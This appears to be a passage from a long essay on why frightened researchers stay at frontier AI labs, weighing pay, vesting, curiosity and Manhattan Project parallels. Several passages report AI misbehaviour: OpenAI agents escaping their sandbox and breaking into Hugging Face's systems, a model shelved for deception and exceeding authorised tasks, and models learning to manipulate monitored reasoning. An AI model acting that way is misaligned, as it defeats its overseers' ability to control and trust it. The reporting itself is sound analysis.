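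He joined Anthropic because he thought some useful things are much easier to do inside a lab. Staff there can test safety methods on the strongest models, publish evidence of alarming behaviour, set an example of careful testing and support good regulation. He guessed, without much confidence, that these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race. He also thought that working there could be right even if they don't, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation if her own work counteracts the harm.

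That defence suits Carlsmith's job much better than it suits an engineer's in pretraining. He concedes that someone who joins an organisation will, by default, strengthen whatever it already does, as an engineer does when she makes training runs faster. She can't say that her daily work pushes against the company's direction, so the defence works for her only if Anthropic as a whole is good for the world, and Carlsmith was unsure that it is.

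One reader found the essay incredible and thought it a complete justification for *not* taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently. The first reader also suggested that Carlsmith could have done more good by working towards a treaty. This is harder to answer, because he chose not to explain how he had compared the job with his alternatives. He did name some conditions for leaving. Anthropic had agreed that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there, and he would consider it a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write as much as he wanted. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave.

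Jakub Pachocki is a more puzzling case because, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he directs the research that makes its models stronger. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls that around 2017 OpenAI decided it needed far more computing power than it had planned. It believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence how advanced AI affects the world. In 2026 he gives nearly the same reason for steering OpenAI's research towards AI that improves itself, although he doubts that the research community as a whole should be speeding up.

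Influence therefore requires much more than it did in 2017, when it took a larger budget for chips. It now requires automating AI research, the development that worries Pachocki most. If OpenAI does whatever is necessary to stay at the frontier, it can use its influence for many things, but not for anything that would make it fall behind.

Pachocki also argues that progress on safety has usually come out of progress on capability. His best recent example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which nobody could have done before reasoning models existed. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing the reasoning so that training gives them no direct reason to hide bad intentions. People or other models can then check the reasoning for signs of trouble.

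But OpenAI's tests show that this method is becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing anything down, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. The same progress in capability that made the method possible is now weakening it. Pachocki hopes that researchers can fix it, and he wants automated researchers to work on alignment. Carlsmith had the same hope but was gloomier about it, because people would be relying on AI systems to make rapid progress in a field where the most serious mistakes allow no second attempt. People are also becoming less able to check these systems' work, and the systems might be working against them.

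Pachocki considers defence the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly. He thinks people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to secure computer systems, stop rogue agents and protect against engineered germs. This is a good reason to give defenders the best models that already exist, but it is a reason to build stronger ones only if somebody else will do so anyway, so that part of the case depends on the race argument.

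### When the fears were tested

If frightened insiders have influence, their companies should sometimes act against their own commercial interests because of it. Carlsmith distrusted any hope that required Anthropic to do this in a serious way.

OpenAI has faced two such tests since the summer of 2026. In August its agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. The pause must have been partial or brief, because on August 28, according to Fortune, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the model it released to the public in early September.

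The other test was GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. This is the best evidence that safety staff at a frontier lab can change a major decision, though commercial caution may explain part of the decision, since few customers want an agent that deceives them.

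The concession was limited, however. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026), so customers waited only weeks. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a lab from using the model itself or training the next one. The danger that Coxon and Pachocki describe comes from models that help build their own successors, which can happen entirely inside the company. So far, insiders have had more visible influence on what OpenAI releases than on what it develops.

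By his own account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, and after three and a half years he was among its longest-serving employees. Few employees would seem better placed to influence the company. Yet he concluded that OpenAI's habit of looking for problems and then improving its guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger. He could improve each report but couldn't change the pace of the launches. According to 不懂经, he had worked on twelve of them, and he and his colleagues rushed from one to the next with hardly any time to consider deeper changes.

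Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its agreement never to criticise it, told New York Magazine that the company's leaders were very good at hearing people out and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. His name for the reasoning he kept hearing at the labs is, roughly, "moral debt". The company will first gain power and credibility, and then use them to do good. Since it gains power by building the technology it fears, it takes the risks now and can keep postponing the good as long as it has competitors.

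Most interviewees knew about the risks when they joined, and some joined because of them. They later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Coxon made up his mind after discussing the coming year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. He came away thinking that some people there no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, let alone international cooperation.

The powerlessness explanation predicts that people leave when they start to believe that leaving will achieve something. These people seem to have left when they stopped believing that staying would achieve anything, which is what we should expect if hope of influence had kept them there. But the magazine spoke only to people who had left, and anyone whose influence is working has presumably stayed. Insiders do sometimes get their way, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports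 one case from internal messages.

Coxon also told the magazine that staying at a lab is a way to cope with feeling powerless. A researcher who can watch the next model train feels involved, and therefore a little safer. If he is right, some people who say they stay for influence have mistaken being close to the decisions for having a say in them. A researcher could check whether this is true of her by writing down each year what her employer did differently because of her. If the list is empty three years in a row, she probably stays for some other reason.

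### Did safety-minded staff speed up the race?

Some critics think insiders have had plenty of influence, all of it harmful. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that even researchers who work only on safety do harm at the leading labs. In Ellen's view, methods for inspecting and aligning models make them easier to sell, and research on dangerous abilities gives colleagues ideas for new ones. Managers can move safety staff onto product work, and a reputation for safety helps a lab recruit idealists and win over politicians. Ellen also doubts that safety methods can ever catch up while other engineers at the labs keep making the models more complex.

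There is some historical support for this criticism. Before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He was interested in them partly for safety reasons, because he wanted a model good enough to discuss human values with people and learn from their feedback. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes how he pushed to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once, when some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. He wanted OpenAI to build it fast but release it slowly, to give the company time to make it safe. But GPT-3 prompted researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to ask their bosses for money to build something like it.

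His circle expected that somebody else would soon have done the same if they hadn't. That was far less obvious in 2020 than it is now. Google had invented the underlying technology, but its executives didn't fully commit until ChatGPT alarmed them at the end of 2022, and Chinese investors also waited for proof that such models could make money. The argument that somebody else would do it anyway was probably weak when these researchers first relied on it, and they helped make it stronger for everyone who came after them. Ellen thinks they brought the current boom forward by years. Nobody can test this, and an estimate of one or two years seems easier to defend than a longer one.

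Carlsmith accepts that Amodei's early work sped up the field, but he thinks parts of the safety community have been too scrupulous about avoiding such side effects. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that a job at a lab can be the best step for some of its readers, even when the job isn't in safety. Ellen answered that many people would click through to the lab's advertisement without reading the organisation's warnings.

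A commenter on Ellen's post went further and defended capability work by people who fear its results. The commenter argued that the labs will probably build superintelligence with or without them, and that someone less worried would do the job about as well. The commenter also argued that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a lab full of worried people will behave better than one they have all left. In the commenter's view, a capability engineer also sees more of what the company is building than a safety researcher does, and colleagues can't dismiss her alarm as part of her job.

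The hope of improving the outcome is the best argument for researchers who keep building systems they fear, and Coxon's resignation supports one part of it. He worked on capability, and his warning reached a far larger audience than any safety researcher's had. But he gave it as he was leaving, and the argument works only for engineers who speak up while they still work there. If beliefs converge, a worried newcomer among a thousand calm colleagues is more likely to become calm than to alarm the others.

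### How much risk could the benefits justify?

If a button could safely pause every AI developer on earth for five years, a researcher who stays because of the race should press it. One who stays because she expects AI to bring cures, abundance or a longer life might refuse, and she wouldn't need to feel powerless in any sense to stay.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones worked out how much danger such benefits could justify. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but also has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use it for as long as it likes and then switch it off for good. At the start, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value each year of life more and extra consumption less, so at some point they should switch the AI off. In the model, that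 point comes when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk.

How soon they get there depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption:

| What each further doubling of consumption adds to wellbeing | Years before stopping | Growth in consumption | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
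| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4 percent |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2 percent |

In the top row, a sensible society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. In the other rows, it stops within five years. Economists have some evidence about how people value slightly more income, but none about how they would value 55 times as much, so a researcher can find support in this model for almost any level of risk she already favours.

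Jones also found that the prospect of longer lives makes the case for taking risks much stronger, because extra years lose their appeal more slowly than extra spending. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die. If superintelligence ended ageing, and people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years on average. Building it would then raise the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 percent.

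Few people would swap 40 certain years of life for a 5 percent chance of 1,400, although the gamble is worth 70 years on average. Bostrom also considers versions in which later years count for less, and finds that high risks are often still worth taking. But even if launching superintelligence now is better than never building it, waiting may be better still. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would save nearly all of them, and launching it today carries a 20 percent risk, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If a year of safety research lowers the risk by a full point, as assumed earlier, it is better to wait.

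Bostrom concludes that the best course is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Carlsmith thinks that even an entirely selfish person should probably want to delay superintelligence by at least a few years. They disagree more about how much safety each year of delay would add, which nobody knows, than about the value of a long life.

Jones's simple example includes no safety research that could lower the yearly risk, and no rival who might carry on after society switches its AI off. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and counting them would make even a long delay easier to justify.

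Both also calculate what would be best for people but leave out whether those people agree. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even for an operation that any reasonable patient would want. Averages also hide conflicts between old and young. With the same 20 percent risk, a man of 85 who has a one-in-ten chance of dying this year should want to wait a year only if that lowers the risk by about nine points. A ten-year-old, whose chance of dying this year is about one in 10,000, should want to wait if it lowers the risk by even a hundredth of a point.

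Researchers disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he might accept a risk of catastrophe as high as 2 percent in return for what AI could teach us. Carlsmith and Evan Hubinger both put the actual risk at 10 percent or more, and Carlsmith says that medical and economic benefits don't currently justify it. He thinks only the likelihood that someone else will build superintelligence could justify trying to build it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. It may be sensible for a researcher to risk her own remaining 40 years for a chance at 1,400, but she can't do so without also risking everyone else's lives.

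## How much do pay, curiosity and workplace life matter?

A researcher can stay at a frontier lab without having a view on who would replace her or which lab should win. She may just be very well paid, enjoy the problems she works on and like her colleagues. Such motives keep people in all sorts of jobs, but it is hard to tell whether they are strong enough to keep someone building a technology she thinks might kill her.

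### What the labs pay

OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based pay in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts that average at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they went public. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month by November 2026.

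These averages include recruiters and lawyers, and sought-after researchers can earn far more. In summer 2025, Meta tried to hire a new AI team from its rivals, and Sam Altman said on a podcast that it was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that those offers were more complicated than a signing bonus. But The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and accepted when Meta doubled the offer.

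Dario Amodei said that many of his employees had turned Meta down and that he would not try to match its offers. They may have stayed out of devotion to Anthropic's mission, but staying was also an excellent investment, so their refusals don't show which motive mattered. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Each old share gained less than that 24-fold rise suggests, because Anthropic had issued new ones in between.

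Fore (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that, at the listing price of $83, Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion in shares and options, or $44 million each on average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, quotes an estimate that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 employees have more than $10 million and 600 early ones have more than $100 million. If that is right, the typical employee has about $10 million, and a few hundred people pull the average up. Most of this wealth is still on paper. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company's 2026 earnings. At the listing price, a person with $10 million could take out $1 million at once and $3.5 million later, before tax.

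So most long-serving Anthropic employees can't be staying because they need the money. Need is an especially poor explanation for the most frightened ones if Samuel Marks is right that worry rises with seniority, because senior people usually have the most shares. Some of them may still want more money.

### What it costs to leave

Being rich is different from having a lot to lose by leaving. Suppose a new engineer receives $6 million in shares that vest, or become hers to keep, evenly over four years. If she leaves after a week, she loses nearly all of it. If she leaves after three years, she keeps $4.5 million and loses $1.5 million, plus any further grants the lab would have given her. Because vested shares make it easier to leave and unvested shares make it harder, money should give new recruits a stronger reason to stay than it gives colleagues who are already millionaires.

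Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its shares begin to vest after six. He told Axios that he no longer had “anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation”. Another ten weeks or so at the company would have given him some shares on the day of the listing. The size of his grant is not public, but he probably gave up a large sum that he could afford to lose, since he still holds shares in OpenAI. Axios also pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably collected their shares.

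OpenAI cut the time new employees must wait for their equity to start vesting from twelve months to six in April 2025, and abolished the wait that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The company said it wanted new employees to take more risks. The change also lets someone who dislikes what she finds there leave within weeks and keep a few shares.

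OpenAI's exit terms used to be much harsher. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him for life from criticising the company and forbidden him to mention that the agreement existed. His refusal put about $1.7 million in vested shares at risk. OpenAI has since removed the promise not to criticise it from its standard exit papers. People who resign today give up future pay, as they would at any company, and must still keep OpenAI's secrets, but they can publicly call it reckless. Since January 2026, a California law has also protected some lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

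Many employees of AI companies have had the chance to sell their shares. In late 2024, about 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell shares worth millions to the Japanese investor SoftBank (Goldman, 2024). In 2026, Anthropic arranged a similar sale at a valuation of $350 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*, investors wanted to buy $6 billion of shares, but staff sold less because they were waiting for the company to go public. People who were desperate to leave and lacked only the cash would have sold. The employees who kept their shares apparently preferred to bet on the company, and its valuation then more than quadrupled.

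Visas make it harder for some of the others to quit. Someone on an H-1B visa who resigns usually has 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the United States. No lab publishes how many of its researchers this affects, but the number could be large. The think tank MacroPolo found that only 37 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in the country. Many of the rest have probably become permanent residents or citizens since. A frontier researcher could also find another sponsor faster than almost anyone, so the visa makes it harder to live on savings or campaign full time than to change jobs. Anil, the invented engineer with a sponsored visa and a baby on the way, could move to a bank but could not easily take a year off to warn people about AI.

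Employment contracts restrict people less than one might expect. California courts don't enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Britain allows them, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some of its British staff away from rivals for up to a year while paying them. Such an arrangement would help a researcher who fears AI and wants to stop building it, because they would have an income for up to a year after they stopped.

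### “Too sweet”

At a scientific meeting in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but “the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet”. The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian reported the exchange in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015) and noted that Hinton's words echoed Oppenheimer's “technically sweet”.

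Hinton's answer is better evidence than most statements about motives, because it does him no credit and he passed over more respectable reasons to give it. But in 2015 he also thought that machines would not match people before 2070, when he would be 122. Curiosity is easier to follow when the danger is half a century away and will fall on other people. By 2023 he thought machines might match people soon, and he left Google. His case shows that curiosity can outweigh a distant fear, but not that it would keep someone working who expects the worst within ten years, as some of today's researchers do.

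Curiosity ties people to their employers more closely than it used to. A mathematician who leaves a university can keep working on her problem, but a researcher who wants to know what happens when a training run gets ten times bigger needs tens of thousands of chips, and only a handful of companies would let her use them. If she works anywhere else, she will learn the answer only if one of those companies publishes it. These companies also pay the most, so it is hard to tell from a researcher's choice of job whether she took it out of curiosity or for the money.

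### What researchers told Jasmine Sun

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", has spent more time than most outsiders asking lab researchers how they see their work. She interviewed researchers at the frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each, about how they expected AI to change the world. Some were friends or acquaintances and others were strangers. She described their answers in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded for 80,000 Hours in June 2026.

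Sun asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whether libertarian, left-wing or uninterested in politics, had no idea. They expected AI to destroy a great many jobs within a few years and young people to have an especially hard time. Sun also said it was not uncommon for them to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10 percent. She would not build something she thought was that dangerous, so she asked them why they did.

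The most common answer was optimism. These researchers accepted that AI would do harm along the way, but they expected it to cure all disease, perhaps end death, and make everything so cheap that nobody would need to work for a living. Sun thought many of them were sincerely inspired by this. If so, they are closer to people who think the benefits justify the risk than to people who feel trapped.

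The other common answer was technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed path and that somebody will therefore build superintelligence whatever anyone decides. In Sun's paraphrase, a worried researcher at Anthropic thinks that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on without Anthropic, hopes he can at least make the product safer, and concludes that he “might as well get my bag”, meaning take the money. His powerlessness lets him ignore the danger when he decides whether to take the job, but it isn't what attracts him to it. If nothing he does will change the risk, working at a lab makes him richer if things go well and no more likely to die if they don't.

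Some people join AI labs because they are afraid of what AI will do to everyone outside them. People in Silicon Valley talk about a "permanent underclass" of everyone who owns no part of the AI companies by the time labour loses its value. Sun calls this partly an edgy joke and says most people don't literally believe it, but she has spoken to many young workers who looked for a job at a lab specifically because they were worried about ending up in that underclass. A friend of Sun's, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half of the student's cohort had decided to finish early to join AI labs, and had even chosen dissertation topics with that in mind. Sun also knows independent writers and policy researchers who have joined labs.

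The more jobs someone expects AI to destroy, the more she will want shares in a company that makes it, so this fear draws people to the technology instead of keeping them away. This applies only to economic fears, because shares wouldn't protect anyone from being killed by AI. Sun may also overstate how much the fear of falling into an underclass matters. The Berkeley students could have left early to get access to the chips, or just to take the most exciting jobs in their field.

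Sun has written that “doomer”, a name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Start-ups compete to sound wicked instead. One promises to automate all human labour, and another has used the slogan “Cheat on everything”. But Sun was mainly describing investors and start-up founders, so the stigma may explain little about why frightened researchers keep quiet. She said it was weaker at the labs, where many so-called doomers work and safety research is well respected, partly because pioneers such as Hinton take the danger seriously. She thinks the label does harm earlier, when impressionable young people are choosing between safety and capability work.

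A few of the people she met would not mind if AI took charge. One man at a conference told her he was less worried about what would happen to humans than about “what if the monkeys [humans] are still running the show”. Another influential person said he was more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Both remarks came from casual conversations rather than her hour-long interviews, and she doesn't think such views are common inside the labs. It isn't puzzling that people with these views would build AI, because they don't see the loss of human control as much of a loss.

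Sun's account is the closest thing we have to working researchers' own explanation of why they stay. She did not say how many researchers she interviewed or how many gave each answer. Some were her friends, and nobody can check her off-the-record conversations. Her interviews are therefore good evidence that all of these motives exist, but weak evidence of how common they are. Still, she put optimism ahead of determinism, which is notable because determinism would be a better excuse for staying.

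### How a company can act against its employees' wishes

These motives belong to individuals, but a company might also do something that almost none of its employees want, even if they are all decent people. The online discussion in which an OpenAI researcher described his colleagues began with an essay about how this could happen. The essay starts from the fact that a company loses no more if the world ends than if it goes bankrupt.

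Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing ahead brings a 10 percent chance of extinction, while going slowly brings a 20 percent chance of bankruptcy. A company that cared only about money would race, because that gives it a lower chance of losing everything. Its employees would much rather go slowly, because they can find other jobs after a bankruptcy. The essay lists ways the company might race despite their preference. It presents these as possibilities and makes no claim about which matter most in real labs, but the OpenAI researcher replied to several from his own experience.

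The simplest way is to hire people who won't object, because they don't believe in the danger, are shy about speaking up, or are in circumstances that make them compliant. The OpenAI researcher said that selective hiring was “very real”, but that applicants do much of the selecting themselves, because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI.

Anthropic has selected in nearly the opposite direction. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Former staff told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Axios reported in August 2026 that Amodei has wondered whether newer recruits are joining for the right reasons. All candidates go through a culture interview, and one remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic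 gave up its AI ambitions for safety and the stock went to zero. The question may keep out some people who want only money, but a person who would happily accept that loss because the company decided to stop might also never object if it decided to continue.

Once worried people have joined, a company can isolate them without firing anyone. It can put them in a separate team that rarely talks to the engineers who train the models, then give that team too few chips or let it shrink. The OpenAI researcher could think of only one colleague whom the company had arguably fired for acting on a fear of extinction. That was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, and the researcher called the circumstances complicated. Most of the worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

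A company can also keep information in compartments, so that the engineer who speeds up a training run never sees another team's alarming test result and can't object to it. This probably explains less at the frontier labs than it would at a cigarette company, because the heads of the labs talk about extinction on television, so staff know about the general danger even if a particular plan or result is hidden from them. Amodei says that he takes an "unfiltered" approach inside Anthropic and can be completely candid with employees, Fortune (2026) reported, though he has more reason than anyone to say so. But the same article also covered Anthropic's decision to drop a promise to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures, so employees could read about that decision in the press.

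Employees who know the danger and want to refuse face the collective action problem that Yudkowsky described. An engineer who expects to lose her job if she refuses alone may go along with the work, and so may her colleagues. To outsiders, everybody seems to agree. In this way, a workplace can lead people to believe that their individual choices have no effect, even when they could stop the project together.

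According to the OpenAI researcher, people who care a lot about the danger often end up very stressed, and this is a large part of why they leave. Suppose a lab makes offers to 1,000 researchers, 300 of them worried about extinction. Half of the worried ones decline and everyone else accepts, so 150 of the 850 recruits, or 18 percent, are worried. If 30 percent of the worried recruits and 10 percent of the others then leave each year, worried people make up about 11 percent of those who remain after two years, down from 30 percent of those who received offers, even though nobody has changed their mind and no manager has planned it.

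This selection effect suggests that the labs are full of people who can bear the work because the others have left. If frightened people mostly refuse the work or leave, there are also fewer of them whose staying needs an explanation. Those who remain may be unusually tough, hopeful or fond of the work.

One participant in the discussion warned that explanations of this kind can become impossible to disprove. If a company turns out to have no policy of hiring calm people, a critic can still say that it selects for calm indirectly, for example through "culture fit". He compared this to the difficulty of proving or disproving discrimination against women. A lab could test the explanation by asking applicants about extinction before interviewing them, keeping the answers from its managers, and checking at which stage of hiring it lost the worried ones.

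The OpenAI researcher gave a simpler explanation than any of these when he said that for most people a job is just a job. In his view, most employees were never going to argue about extinction with their colleagues, so nobody has to silence them. He said people avoid projects they think are bound to fail and like to work on whatever is fashionable. A fast-growing company also fills up with what he called little "googletowns" and "amazontowns", where recruits from those firms keep their old habits. Another participant replied that his account fitted a less innocent explanation just as well. OpenAI began with many employees who had strong opinions about the danger, and if they have since left or felt sidelined, the company brought about the calm of those who remain.

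The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that decent people can do harm by switching off the standards by which they normally judge themselves, which he called moral disengagement. They may pass responsibility up to whoever gave the order, spread it over a large group, or compare what they do with something worse. Studies of technologists partly support the first two. The practitioners Orr and Davis studied left the choice of what to build to others, and the engineers Widder and Nafus studied each answered for only one module. Neither study measured moral disengagement, however. The theory also assumes that the person is doing wrong. The race argument compares one's work with something worse, but it may also be true, and we can't use Bandura's theory to tell whether a researcher who believes it is soothing her conscience or has thought the matter through.

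### Telling money from the rest

People are poor judges of their own motives, so asking researchers how much money matters to them won't settle the question. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four pairs of stockings and explained which was the best made. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody mentioned its position. A researcher who says she stays for the mission may likewise be sincere but wrong. She also works in an industry where candidates, as Axios notes, pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and where at least one employer prefers those who sound as if they don't care about money.

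Outsiders make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much money motivates other people. In *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998), Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood, either for nothing or for $15. The payment raised the share who were willing by about ten percentage points, but students guessing how others would answer expected a rise of nearly thirty. So the cynical view that lab employees obviously work there for the money deserves some suspicion too.

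What researchers do is more informative, starting with where they go when they leave a lab. They still move often between the leading labs, and money plays a large part, according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO担忧曝光* (2026). Someone who changes labs for better pay can't have stayed at the first because they believed only that lab could be trusted with superintelligence. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, he planned to study poetry, but PC Gamer noted that three other recent leavers seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry. Pay and interesting problems weren't enough to keep Sharma, but people who leave for another AI company have rejected only their employer and still have both.

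How they use the money also matters. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that many of the company's new millionaires plan to buy family homes and support relatives, and that some are considering donations worth millions. *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* (Woo) describes how charities are already courting them, including some that work on wild animal welfare. An engineer who keeps training models but gives most of her fortune to groups that campaign for a slowdown plainly isn't staying for what the money can buy her. She may believe that her donations do more good than her work does harm, and we could check that calculation.

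On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in a newsletter whether the new wealth would cause an exodus (*Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). Counting departures wouldn't tell us much, because rich people also leave jobs to have children or start companies. A better test would compare frightened employees with calm ones who have the same wealth and do the same kind of work. If the frightened ones had stayed because they couldn't afford to leave, they should leave faster than the calm ones once they can sell their shares. If both groups leave at the same rate, money mattered but fear of AI did not. If hardly anyone in either group leaves, we should look to curiosity, friendship, status or hope for an explanation. We can next make this comparison when staff can sell that further 35 percent.

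A lab could learn more by offering its capability researchers a move to safety work with the same salary, shares and visa. A researcher who is frightened, able to do the new job and convinced that it is useful would give up only her current research problem and colleagues, so if she refused, neither pay nor her visa could be the reason.

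## Why did earlier scientists keep building what they feared?

Motives are easier to judge once people have retired and their papers are public. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) compares people who fear AI and still build it to the participants in the Manhattan Project, who built the first atomic bombs. A senior person at an AI start-up had told him that humanity had about a 50 percent chance of extinction, but "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". The wartime physicists had no prospect of shares worth millions, so their case shows what else can keep people at such work.

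### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the bomb because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home to Britain.

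Many of his colleagues at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had joined for the same reason, but they stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat describes why. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations would come true. These scientists meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others were willing to put off that debate until peace came, because they believed the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, had no scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

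Nobody on Rotblat's list says that someone else would have done the job. Fearing for one's career is a mild form of not being free to object, and the majority resemble the Australian AI practitioners who left decisions about a system's purpose to their employers and clients. Rotblat had to reconstruct his list, because he was writing forty years later and had not been allowed to discuss the matter with colleagues once he gave notice. But his colleagues could have offered better excuses than curiosity, so it is more believable that many of them gave that reason.

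Rotblat's departure does not fit the powerlessness explanation well, because he had little reason to think that leaving would achieve anything. When he asked to go, security officers produced a file accusing him of spying for the Soviets. He showed that much of it was invented. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. Rotblat could not warn the public or persuade his colleagues, but he sailed on Christmas Eve because the work had lost its purpose.

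According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. If others left for moral reasons and were also ordered to keep quiet about it, the records might show only that they had family troubles. Secrecy also kept the public from objecting to a bomb it had never heard of. Today's AI researchers can announce their resignations to millions of people, and the heads of their companies describe the danger on television.

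### After Germany's defeat

Richard Feynman, then in his twenties, also joined the Manhattan Project because of the German threat. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, the transcript of a 1981 BBC interview, he says it was immoral of him to forget why he had started. When Germany fell, it never occurred to him to ask whether he should go on. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he says. He remembers drumming on a jeep during the celebrations at Los Alamos while Robert Wilson, who had brought him into the project, sat moping about the terrible thing they had made. By his account, people start for a good reason, come to enjoy the work, and stop thinking.

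He did later feel that disaster was inevitable. Soon after Hiroshima, he sat in a New York restaurant and worked out how much of the city one bomb would destroy. For a while, when he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were foolish because everything would soon be destroyed. But this despair came after the bomb was finished, so it cannot explain why he helped build it.

Rotblat and Feynman had good reason to accept the race argument when they did, because nobody could yet rule out a German bomb. Nearly everyone kept working after that race ended, which suggests that AI researchers may not stop as soon as their rivals do. But the war with Japan went on until August 1945 and gave people a new reason to continue, so we can't tell how many would have stayed if Japan had surrendered in May, as Germany did.

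Some scientists did object together. Leo Szilard, who in 1939 had pressed the American government to take up atomic research, drafted a petition in July 1945 asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs in that phase of the war. According to Szilard's *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people at the project's Chicago laboratory signed this version, and he then rewrote it to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), had 69 co-signers and is dated July 17, the day after the first atomic bomb test.

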